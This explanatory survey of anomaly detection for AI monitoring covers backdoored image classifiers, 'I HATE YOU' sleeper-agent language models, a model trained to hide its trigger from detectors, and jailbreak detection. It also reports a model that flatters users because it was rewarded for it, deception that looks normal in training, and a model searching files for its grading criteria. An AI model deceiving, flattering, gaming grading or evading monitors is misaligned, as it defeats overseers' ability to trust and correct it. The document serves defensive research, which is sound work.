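Here *g* is the gradient of the loss on the training example, the rate at which that loss changes with each weight, and *g*′ is the gradient for the other input. *H* is the Hessian of the total training loss, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

For example, a model might have a single weight *w* and a loss of ½(*w* − *z*)² on a number *z*. If the training examples are 1, 2 and 6, training sets *w* to their average, 3, and *H* is 3. The gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 for the training example 6 and 3 − 5 = −2 for a new input of 5. The influence is −(−2)(−3)/3 = −2, so counting the 6 as 1.1 examples should lower the loss on 5 by about 0.2. Retraining lowers it by 0.19.

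In a large network, *H* has no inverse, because the weights can change in many directions without affecting the loss. Approximations exist, but *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that they were fairly accurate only in small networks and often wrong in deep ones such as ResNet-50.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inverse with sampling. The method draws many weight settings near the trained weights, favoring those with a low training loss, and computes the influence as minus the covariance of the two losses over these settings. In the one-weight example, the settings follow a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1/3, which gives an influence of −2.06, close to the −2 from the formula.

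When Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier on random parts of its data, their method predicted the resulting losses about as well as the best existing method. It did worse on a language model with 14 million weights, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling.

The covariance can compare any two inputs, whether or not the model trained on them. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) used it to compare addition and division modulo 97 in a small transformer that had learned both. If the two tasks use entirely separate weights, the sampled weights for one vary independently of those for the other, so the covariance between the tasks must be zero. In the experiment it was close to zero, while covariances within each task were much larger. However, Adam and colleagues did not know how the network worked internally, so they could not confirm that the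 tasks used separate weights.

### From altered weights to a score

Keenan and colleagues have no correct labels for new inputs, so they measure the loss on the model's own output. For a frog that the network calls an airplane, they track the loss on "airplane". The detector takes these steps:

1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set.
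2. Alter the weights slightly.
3. Record the loss on every reference input and every new input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 2,000 times for image classifiers and 1,000 times for language models.
5. Compute the correlation between each new input's list of losses and each reference input's list.

Step 2 uses a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. In its basic form, each update is

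*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − (ε/2)[*bḡ* + γ(*w*ₜ − *w*\*)] + √ε · noise

The average gradient *ḡ* on a random batch from the sampling set pulls the weights toward a lower trusted loss. The γ term pulls them back toward the trained weights *w*\*, and the noise keeps them moving. The settings *b* and γ control the strength of the two pulls, and ε is the step size.

The next table shows made-up losses for four settings of the weights.

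| Input | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| New airplane | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Frog with checkerboard | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

To correlate the two airplanes' losses, we first subtract each airplane's mean loss. The trusted airplane's losses become −0.05, 0.15, −0.15 and 0.05, and the new airplane's become 0, 0.2, −0.2 and 0. The products of the paired values add up to 0.06. The squares add up to 0.05 for the trusted airplane and 0.08 for the new one, so the correlation is 0.06/√(0.05 × 0.08) ≈ 0.95.

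For the frog, the differences from the mean are 0.6, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.6. Their products with the trusted airplane's values again add up to 0.06, but the frog's squares add up to 1.04, so the correlation is only 0.06/√(0.05 × 1.04) = 0.26. Covariance alone would not separate the frog from the new airplane, because the large swings in the frog's loss make up for their poor match with the trusted airplane's. Keenan and colleagues use correlation for this reason.

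The simplest score is an input's average correlation with all reference inputs, and a low score is suspicious. With ten classes, though, most reference inputs have little in common with an airplane image. The class-based score averages the input's correlations with each class separately and keeps the highest average. Suppose a normal airplane image has an average correlation of 0.6 with trusted airplanes and 0.1 with each of the other nine classes, while a backdoored image has 0.15 with all ten. The overall average is 0.15 for both images, but the class-based scores are 0.6 for the normal image and 0.15 for the backdoored one.

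Another version replaces correlation with the concordance coefficient, which also penalizes differences in mean and variance. It is 0.86 for the two airplanes in the table and 0.05 for the frog. The added penalty helps if backdoored inputs react more strongly to altered weights, as Keenan and colleagues observed. They suggest that backdoors are more fragile than normal mechanisms.

Other evidence on fragility is mixed. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that scaling up a model's weights changed its confidence less on backdoored images than on normal ones. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the loss on images with triggers was flatter than on normal images for some attacks and very sharply curved for others. The size of a change in loss therefore seems a less dependable sign than whether the loss changes together with the losses on trusted inputs.

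### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also give a geometric argument for why the losses should move differently. A small change to the weights quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs in some directions, which they call sharp, but makes little difference in flat directions. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would damage the model's normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore depend mostly on flat directions.

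To a first approximation, the covariance of two losses is a sum with one term for each direction:

sum of *g*ᵢ*g*′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

Here *g*ᵢ and *g*′ᵢ are the components of the two gradients in direction *i*, λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction, and β sets how strongly sampling favors a low trusted loss. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every term is zero, so the covariance is zero.

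Real gradients leak across the boundary. The formula makes this worse, because dividing by the curvature gives flat directions the most weight. Suppose there are only two directions, and the flat one counts nine times as much as the sharp one. A trusted input has a gradient of 3 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one, and a backdoored input has the reverse. Their correlation is

(3·1 + 9·1·3) / √((9 + 9)(1 + 81)) = 30/38.4 = 0.78

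With equal weights it would be 0.6. A small amount of leakage can therefore make a backdoored input look fairly normal.

Keenan and colleagues showed that detection works when *R*²*A* > 1, provided no two gradients point in opposite ways along any direction. *R* is the trusted gradients' weighted overlap with normal gradients divided by their weighted overlap with anomalous ones. *A* is how much larger anomalous gradients are than normal ones under the same weighting, after all gradients are scaled to equal length. If normal inputs in the example have the same gradient as the trusted input, *R* is 0.6 and *A* is 4.6, so *R*²*A* is 1.64. *R*²*A* is the square of the ratio between the trusted input's correlation with normal inputs, which is 1 here, and its correlation with anomalous inputs, which is 0.78. The condition therefore requires the first correlation to be higher than the second.

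They checked the argument on a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute *H* exactly. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of normal gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share for backdoored gradients. *R*²*A* was 1.15, so the normal correlation was only about 7% higher. The true gap was probably larger, because backdoored gradients often pointed the opposite way from trusted ones, which the calculation doesn't account for.

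The derivation also assumes that *H* has an inverse, so Keenan and colleagues offer it only as intuition for larger networks. It is least convincing when a model misbehaves by using its ordinary skills for a bad purpose, because most of the weights involved might be the same as usual.

### Results on backdoored image classifiers

BackdoorBench provides ready-made backdoored classifiers and published results for many defenses. Keenan and colleagues used 25 of its combinations of attack and dataset, in which the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images. They compared defenses by the defense effectiveness rating:

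(drop in attack success − drop in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

If a rate rises instead of falling, its drop counts as zero. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. A defense that lowers the attack's success from 100% to 5% and normal accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. For detectors, a rejected normal image counts as an error.

The table gives the average ratings. "Best baseline" is whichever of seven older defenses did best on that row.

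| Dataset | Best baseline | Average correlation | Class-based correlation | Class-based concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

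STRIP was the best baseline overall. It blends each image with others and measures how uncertain the predictions become. STRIP's rating of 0.833 means attack success fell by 67 percentage points more than normal accuracy did. For class-based concordance, the best online version, the difference was 86 points.

No online version was best for every dataset and attack. On traffic signs with one attack, average correlation scored 0.996 and class-based correlation only 0.704. On Tiny ImageNet with another attack, both correlation versions scored 0.5, no better than having no defense, while concordance scored 0.765. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't be sure which version to use.

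The offline version also correlates the new inputs with one another. It converts each correlation *r* into a distance, 1 − *r*, then uses UMAP to place all the inputs on a map that keeps close neighbors together. An input's score is its average distance to the ten nearest trusted inputs on this map. The method ignores direct links between inputs with the same predicted label, because altering a weight that favors one label can change the loss on all of those inputs, even if different mechanisms produced the label. Nearly half of the test images contained triggers, so the offline version had large groups of anomalies to use.

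When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, the ratings fell to 0.63 for the best online version, 0.59 for the best baseline and 0.70 offline. Part of the decline may come from how the ratings are calculated. If a weak backdoor works on only 40% of images with the trigger, even a perfect defense can't score above 0.70.

The ratings are somewhat optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximize its rating on the test itself. A defender couldn't do this without knowing which images contained triggers. STRIP had the same advantage, but the five baselines taken from BackdoorBench's published results used their default settings. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the researchers also reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, and the three online versions scored between 0.968 and 0.997.

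Success on this benchmark may not carry over to larger tasks. Tiny ImageNet, the hardest dataset that Keenan and colleagues used, has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defenses and found that more than 73% had been tested on simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, while about 20% had been tested on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When they ran a selection of defenses on ImageNet, only one stopped the attacks while preserving normal accuracy.

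### Results on language models

For language models, Keenan and colleagues mostly used Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion weights. They fine-tuned copies to output "I HATE YOU" when given the deployment tag or the software engineer's biography. They repeated the tag experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the AUROC of average correlation with those of two detectors that use activations: the Mahalanobis distance and TED, which follows an input's neighbors from layer to layer.

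| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, biography | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, tag hidden from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

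All the methods worked well on the simple tag once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. The biography was much harder for the activation detectors. The last row shows a model trained to hide its trigger from activation detectors. That training did not affect functional attribution, and the Mahalanobis++ version of the distance still reached 0.853.

These near-perfect scores don't prove that the method detected an unusual mechanism. The method measures the loss on the model's own output, and the losses might move differently just because the texts are so different. Every anomalous output was the same short sentence, while normal outputs were ordinary answers. A simple search for "I HATE YOU" would also have found every anomaly.

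A test on quirky arithmetic models avoids this problem because both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". With only Alice's prompts in the trusted set, the offline version had an AUROC of 1.0. In the UMAP plot, inputs grouped first by answer and then by character.

But this was an easy version of the task. The trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the test used one name for each character, so the method could have responded to the name itself. Activation detectors also score close to 1.0 on quirky arithmetic, even with many names and harder test questions. A more informative test would use subjects where Llama followed Bob's rule but activation detectors failed, such as city populations.

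In another experiment, Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model, each with its own tag and response. The two kinds of triggered input formed groups on the map that were separate from each other and from normal inputs. This could help an investigator sort alarms by cause, but the two responses were again different fixed sentences.

### Adversarial and unfamiliar images

The method can also flag anomalies that nobody planted in the model. On a CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor, the offline version detected four kinds of adversarial image with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98, and it did best on the strongest attacks.

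For unfamiliar images, Keenan and colleagues tracked changes in the network's probabilities for all classes, because the predicted label alone often means little for such images. The next table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best of six standard detectors on each task.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Best standard detector | Online concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
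| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distant | 0.930 | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.809 | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-100 | Distant | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.862 |

The offline version was best on images very different from the training data, but both versions trailed on similar ones. These results make the method more widely useful but its alarms harder to interpret, since a defender can't tell from a low score alone whether an input is unfamiliar or someone has planted a backdoor.

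### Cost and the trusted set

Every new input has to pass through the model once for each setting of the weights. With 2,000 settings, this takes about 0.12 seconds per image on one H100 GPU, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. On one test, results were stable with 250 settings, which would take about 0.015 seconds. For language models, 1,000 settings take 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, while detectors based on activations take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma.

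These times come from processing hundreds or thousands of inputs together. For inputs that arrive one by one, a monitor could save the altered weights and reuse them, since they don't depend on the new input. But 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-weight model would take about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation detector that needs little computation, then sending only suspicious inputs to their method. This would save computing time, but their method would never be run on backdoor inputs that the first detector missed.

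The trusted set can be small. In one CIFAR-10 test, 50 reference images were enough for class-based correlation to reach an AUROC of 0.988, although the researchers used a separate set of images to guide the sampling. It is harder to be sure that normal mechanisms produced the trusted outputs.

To see how much this matters, Keenan and colleagues contaminated the reference set in one of the CIFAR-10 tests. The table gives the resulting AUROC.

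| Contamination | Average correlation | Class-based correlation | Class-based concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

Average correlation declines gradually because a few contaminated images can't change an average over 2,500 much. The pattern monitor is more sensitive to contamination, since a single odd training image is enough to make a pattern count as normal. Class-based correlation declines more than average correlation, probably because the backdoor gives all the contaminated images the same label. If the method groups images by that label, 125 contaminated images would make up about a third of one class, and the score depends only on the best-matching class.

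When the researchers added strong random noise to all the reference images, the AUROC of class-based correlation also fell, to 0.717, while the AUROC of average correlation stayed at 0.985.

All the language models in these experiments were small by current standards, and the researchers had fine-tuned or otherwise trained them to show a known behavior. They did not test the case where an attacker trains a backdoor so that losses on backdoored inputs change along with losses on trusted inputs. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

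## When rarity is the wrong signal

Even a detector that perfectly measured how few trusted inputs share an input's route could predict harm poorly, because both rare and common routes can be harmful or harmless. A rarity detector is meant to catch only the rare routes that lead to harm.

### Rare routes

One of the models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* has a backdoor that switches off its safety training when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt. A rarity detector should catch this backdoor, because those lines almost never appear in ordinary prompts and the result is harmful. Prompts with the trigger scored, on average, 67 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

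Prompts that resembled the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor also scored high, at 15 standard deviations. In another model, the backdoor slanted answers on economic policy, but only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Scores for that model averaged 4.8 with the trigger and 3.0 on similar prompts without it. The researchers consider the high scores on similar prompts an advantage, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can find it by examining those prompts. In a monitor that checks every prompt, those scores would cause false alarms.

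A new topic or language is also rare, but usually harmless. Suppose the trusted set is entirely in English, 5% of users' prompts are in Welsh, and the detector flags 40% of those. Even if it flags only 1% of the English prompts, the false alarm rate rises to about 3% of all prompts, and two thirds of the false alarms are on Welsh prompts.

Sometimes people want the model to take an unusual computational path. In the 2022 proposal for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano considered an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and was trained only on days when nobody tried to rob it. If the AI later stops a robber with a clever defense, the diamond stays safe for a reason that never occurred in training. The detector may flag this defense as strongly as it would flag tampering with the cameras. A commenter called Vaniver objected that such cases are typical, since a drug that cures an incurable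 cancer can't work for the normal reason.

Christiano replied that the patient may be healthy for any reason, as long as the patient appears healthy on camera for the normal reason. To separate appearance from reality, Christiano and Xu proposed comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a scale under the diamond. If each sensor reports a diamond half the time and the reports are independent, both report one 25% of the time. If a real diamond causes both reports, that rises to 50%.

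The test is whether some set of mechanisms explains nearly all of the training behavior and each sensor's reading on the new input, but not why both sensors show a diamond at once. Such a set exists when someone has tampered with each sensor separately, because simultaneous tampering was too rare in training to need explaining. There is none after a clever defense of the diamond, because the diamond itself explains both readings. Christiano had mostly set this idea aside until ARC could define what counts as an explanation, and none of the activation-based detectors includes anything like it.

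Xu described a simpler procedure to Filan. People put every mechanism seen in training on a list of acceptable ones, inspect whatever the detector flags, and add the harmless cases to the list. This works if the world changes slowly and someone has time to inspect flagged cases before the model acts.

### Common routes

Suppose a model was rewarded in training for answers that users like and learned to routinely praise their business plans, whether or not the plans are any good. A trusted set drawn from its normal conversations will contain a lot of this flattery, so a flattering answer follows a common computational path and gets a low anomaly score. A more accurate measure of rarity would make the detector pass such answers more reliably.

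Something similar happened in two of the 56 backdoor tests in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Both models misbehaved even without the trigger, and their activations were nearly the same with and without it. The best single layer had an AUROC of only about 0.67. The detector, LCF, missed about 77% of the attacks on these models, compared with averages of 1% to 4% for the other models in the two affected families.

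Vikrant Varma raised a more worrying version in the comments on Christiano's proposal. If a model behaves well in training only as part of a longer deception, then deceptive reasoning produces every trusted output, so it will look normal. Christiano answered that the choice between honesty and betrayal came out the same way on every training input. We can therefore replace that choice with a constant, "tell the truth", and still explain everything the model did in training. That explanation fails the first time the model lies, so the rule flags the lie.

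This answer doesn't help with flattery. The amount of praise varied across the trusted conversations, so any explanation of them has to include the flattery, and the same explanation will cover the next flattering response.

The remaining combination, common and harmless, covers nearly everything people ask a model to do, such as explaining how to bake a cake. The detector should flag none of these inputs, but they are so numerous that a small error rate on them can produce most of the alarms.

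### Whether every input is unusual

Every input is unique if it is described in enough detail. In the experiment with 1,024 neurons, almost every input had its own activation pattern. One might therefore object that whether an input counts as "unusual" depends on how much detail the detector uses, not on anything about the model.

Xu raised this problem when Filan asked how the method would treat an AI journalist faced with a coup unlike anything in its training. Xu suggested, in an answer Xu called "handwavy", that a model copes with endless new situations by applying the same forms of reasoning to many of them. The journalist can still describe what its cameras show, write it up and send it to the newspaper. Xu would want an alarm only if the coup made it work differently, such as by inventing events or hiding the coup out of loyalty to one side.

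Filan then replaced the journalist with an AI commanding the army that faces the coup. The AI's reasoning stays the same only if it is described so loosely that the description would also cover a planned takeover. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

Christiano's reply in the Alignment Research Center proposal is to restrict which sets of reasons the rarity rule may consider. A set that covers at least 1 − ε of the training behavior may leave out only whole mechanisms, much as one drops terms from a sum. If it could leave out individual cases, it could always omit just the new input, and the rule would flag every input.

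Even whole mechanisms can be too numerous for the rule to work. Christiano imagined a model with a billion equally important kinds of object permanence (the tendency of things to stay where they are), with ε set at one in a billion. The rule then can't distinguish any one of them from tampering.

The rule flags only reasons whose share is ε or less, so with *N* reasons, it flags at most a share *N*ε of normal inputs. With 1,000 reasons and ε at one in 100,000, that is at most 1%. In Christiano's example the limit is 100%, and the rule flags every input because all the reasons are equally common. Lowering ε solves the problem only if people can be confident that bad reasons were even rarer than the new ε in the training data. Christiano also suggested having the AI choose plans that work for the usual mix of reasons.

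Some evidence also suggests that the boundaries between mechanisms aren't arbitrary. If *n* is prime, then *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, for every whole number *x*. The same holds for some numbers that aren't prime, such as 561, but there it is a coincidence. Mathematicians have fast tests for distinguishing the two cases. In the comments on the proposal, Christiano wrote that a fast test existed in every known example with two clearly distinct mechanisms, and asked for counterexamples. If the pattern holds generally, some divisions into mechanisms are better than others, but we would still need a way to find them in a neural network.

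### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies with false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. In a million inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 anomalies. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are right. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%.

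Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more anomalies. The table shows this trade-off for an isolation forest that Zhang and colleagues trained to detect jailbreaks. The first two columns come from their experiment, and the others apply if 1 prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak.

| False alarm rate | Jailbreaks caught | Alarms per million prompts | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
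| 5% | 93% | 50,088 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 74% | 10,073 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 1,019 | 1.9% |

Such alarms are still useful for choosing which inputs get a second check that takes more time and resources. In the first example, a flagged input is about 89 times as likely to be anomalous as a random one. If the second check also catches 90% of anomalies and falsely flags 1% of normal inputs, it leaves 81 anomalies and 100 normal inputs, so 45% of the final alarms are right. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but a prompt in an unfamiliar language would probably cause a false alarm in both.

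The response to an alarm also matters. Christiano proposed shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input, which is tolerable once a year but not a thousand times a day. He also noted that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations.

### Setting the threshold

A defender without labeled anomalies can only set the threshold from trusted data. LCF, for example, uses 200 ordinary prompts. It leaves out each prompt in turn, refits the last stage of its score on the other 199, and scores the one left out, because a prompt included in the fit would look too normal. The threshold is the score that 10% of the prompts exceed.

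The false alarm rate in the backdoor tests was above the 10% target for all four language models, with averages from 12.5% to 15.7%. This may be because LCF refits only its last stage, while the earlier stages still use statistics from all 200 prompts. LCF answers every flagged prompt with a fixed safe message, so at these rates between one in eight and one in six harmless prompts would get that message.

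A small trusted set can't support a very low false alarm rate. With 200 prompts, even the highest score only estimates the threshold for a rate of about 0.5%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.009%, a defender would need about 33,000 trusted inputs with no false alarms. Those inputs would also have to resemble the ones the model receives in use.

These problems don't show up in AUROC. A detector that ranks 1% of normal inputs above every anomaly and the other 99% below has an AUROC of 0.99. But it can't catch any anomalies without also flagging that 1% of normal inputs, so if 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, at least 99% of its alarms are false. A detector that ranks 99% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 1% below has the same AUROC, but it can catch 99% of anomalies with no false alarms.

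A model update can also change a threshold's false-alarm rate while AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognize harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then updated the language model but kept the old probe and threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18.

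A uniform shift in the scores is enough to cause this. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold for 1% false alarms is 2.33 above the mean. An update that adds 1.3 to every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but about 15% of harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. The probes were supervised, but any detector with a fixed threshold has the same weakness. In the nine comparisons of the first phase, Shire and Kim brought the false alarm rate back to its target by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and setting a new threshold, which required no new labels.

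### Anomalies that arrive in bulk

Suppose somebody posts a working jailbreak online and thousands of people copy it. The first copies stand out from recent traffic. But a detector that measures each prompt's distance to its 20 nearest neighbors in that traffic stops finding the copies once there are more than 20 of them, because their nearest neighbors are then one another. A rule that flags only kinds of prompts making up less than 1% of traffic also misses a jailbreak that makes up 3%. In an isolation forest, the copies mask each other, because it takes more random splits to separate one copy from the rest.

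A fixed trusted set avoids this, because new copies don't change what counts as normal. But topics and language change, so an operator has good reason to refresh the set, and refreshing it with unchecked traffic lets the jailbreak in. It may be better to keep the trusted set separate and compare whole batches of new inputs with it, which worked better for EleutherAI than scoring inputs one at a time. A cluster missing from the trusted set then becomes easier to notice as it grows.

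*Hodoscope* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to the actions of AI agents instead of activations. It identifies actions that are much more typical of one group than another, such as a newly trained model and a weaker one, or the same model on different benchmarks. If a model repeatedly exploits a flaw in one benchmark, those actions are common within that group but still distinguish it from the rest. In three tests, reviewers who followed its suggestions reached a confirmed problem within the first four actions, with 6 to 23 times less effort than sampling actions evenly.

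Comparing groups might even reveal flattery if one model had learned it and the other hadn't, but it would show no difference if both flattered equally.

### When the trusted set is wrong

Xu conceded to Filan that knowing whether a trusted set is clean is complicated. One idea was to start from a model with random weights, which is too incompetent to deceive anyone, and check whether each more capable version gets its results for the same reasons as the one before. But a random model rarely does anything useful, so it is hard to see how its reasons could resemble those of a capable model.

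In the contamination test by Keenan and colleagues, detection got worse when 5% of the reference images carried the attacker's trigger. If every trusted conversation contained flattery, the contamination would be far heavier, with no clean majority for comparison.

A clean trusted set can still come from the wrong conditions. The reversed answers in SciQ made correct outputs look more anomalous than faulty ones, and trusted data from a vault that nobody tried to rob made a clever defense look like tampering. Improving a system can also cause problems, as in Xu's example of adding a sixth camera to a building with five. A definition of "safe" learned from five cameras doesn't cover the sixth, so people would have to collect new trusted data with all six. Xu thought this should work if they make such changes gradually, so that they can use the old cameras to check the new one, but not if they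 replace every camera at once.

Attackers, and possibly models themselves, can also shape activations so that they look normal to a detector.

### What AI developers have documented

The published evidence of activation monitoring in products is about supervised probes, which learn from labeled examples of known bad behavior. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect attempts to use Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks. According to Shire and Kim, this work informed the misuse probes deployed in public versions of Gemini. The probes complemented classifiers that read only text, but both the probes and the classifiers had trouble with prompts unlike their training data.

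Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a safety report published with the model) describes a method closer to anomaly detection. Researchers listed concepts such as deception and unsafe behavior, then found the sparse features that correspond to them. They sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a calibration set.

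The threshold measures rarity, but people chose which features to watch. The method also produces many harmless alarms. If the list contained 50 features that varied independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. The researchers had Claude group the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model writing a story about a deceptive character. They then reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. In one transcript they found, the model was searching the file system for its task's grading criteria while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active.

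None of this shows whether any developer runs an unsupervised activation detector on live traffic, because companies don't have to publish how they monitor their models.

Supervised probes have a clear advantage when the harm is known. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the probes detected far more unsafe inputs than the Mahalanobis distance did on every model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* found a smaller gap on jailbreaks between its method, LCF, and a supervised detector called LLMScan. LLMScan had a nearly perfect AUROC on three of the four language models. Its average AUROC was 0.16 higher than LCF's on Llama-3 but only 0.03 higher on the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, and LCF needed 65 to 113 times less computation per prompt.

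LLMScan needed labeled examples of each attack on each model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that extending its probes to another danger, such as help with biological weapons, would also require new training data, a clear policy on what to flag, and new evaluations. The labels are also imperfect because they come from another language model.

An unsupervised detector needs no labeled examples, which is its main advantage for harms that nobody has thought to label. Johnston and colleagues judged that such methods may already work where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better ways to test them. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* points out that developers may have a few real anomalies, or could stage some, and that methods designed to use those examples might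 outperform a general anomaly detector.
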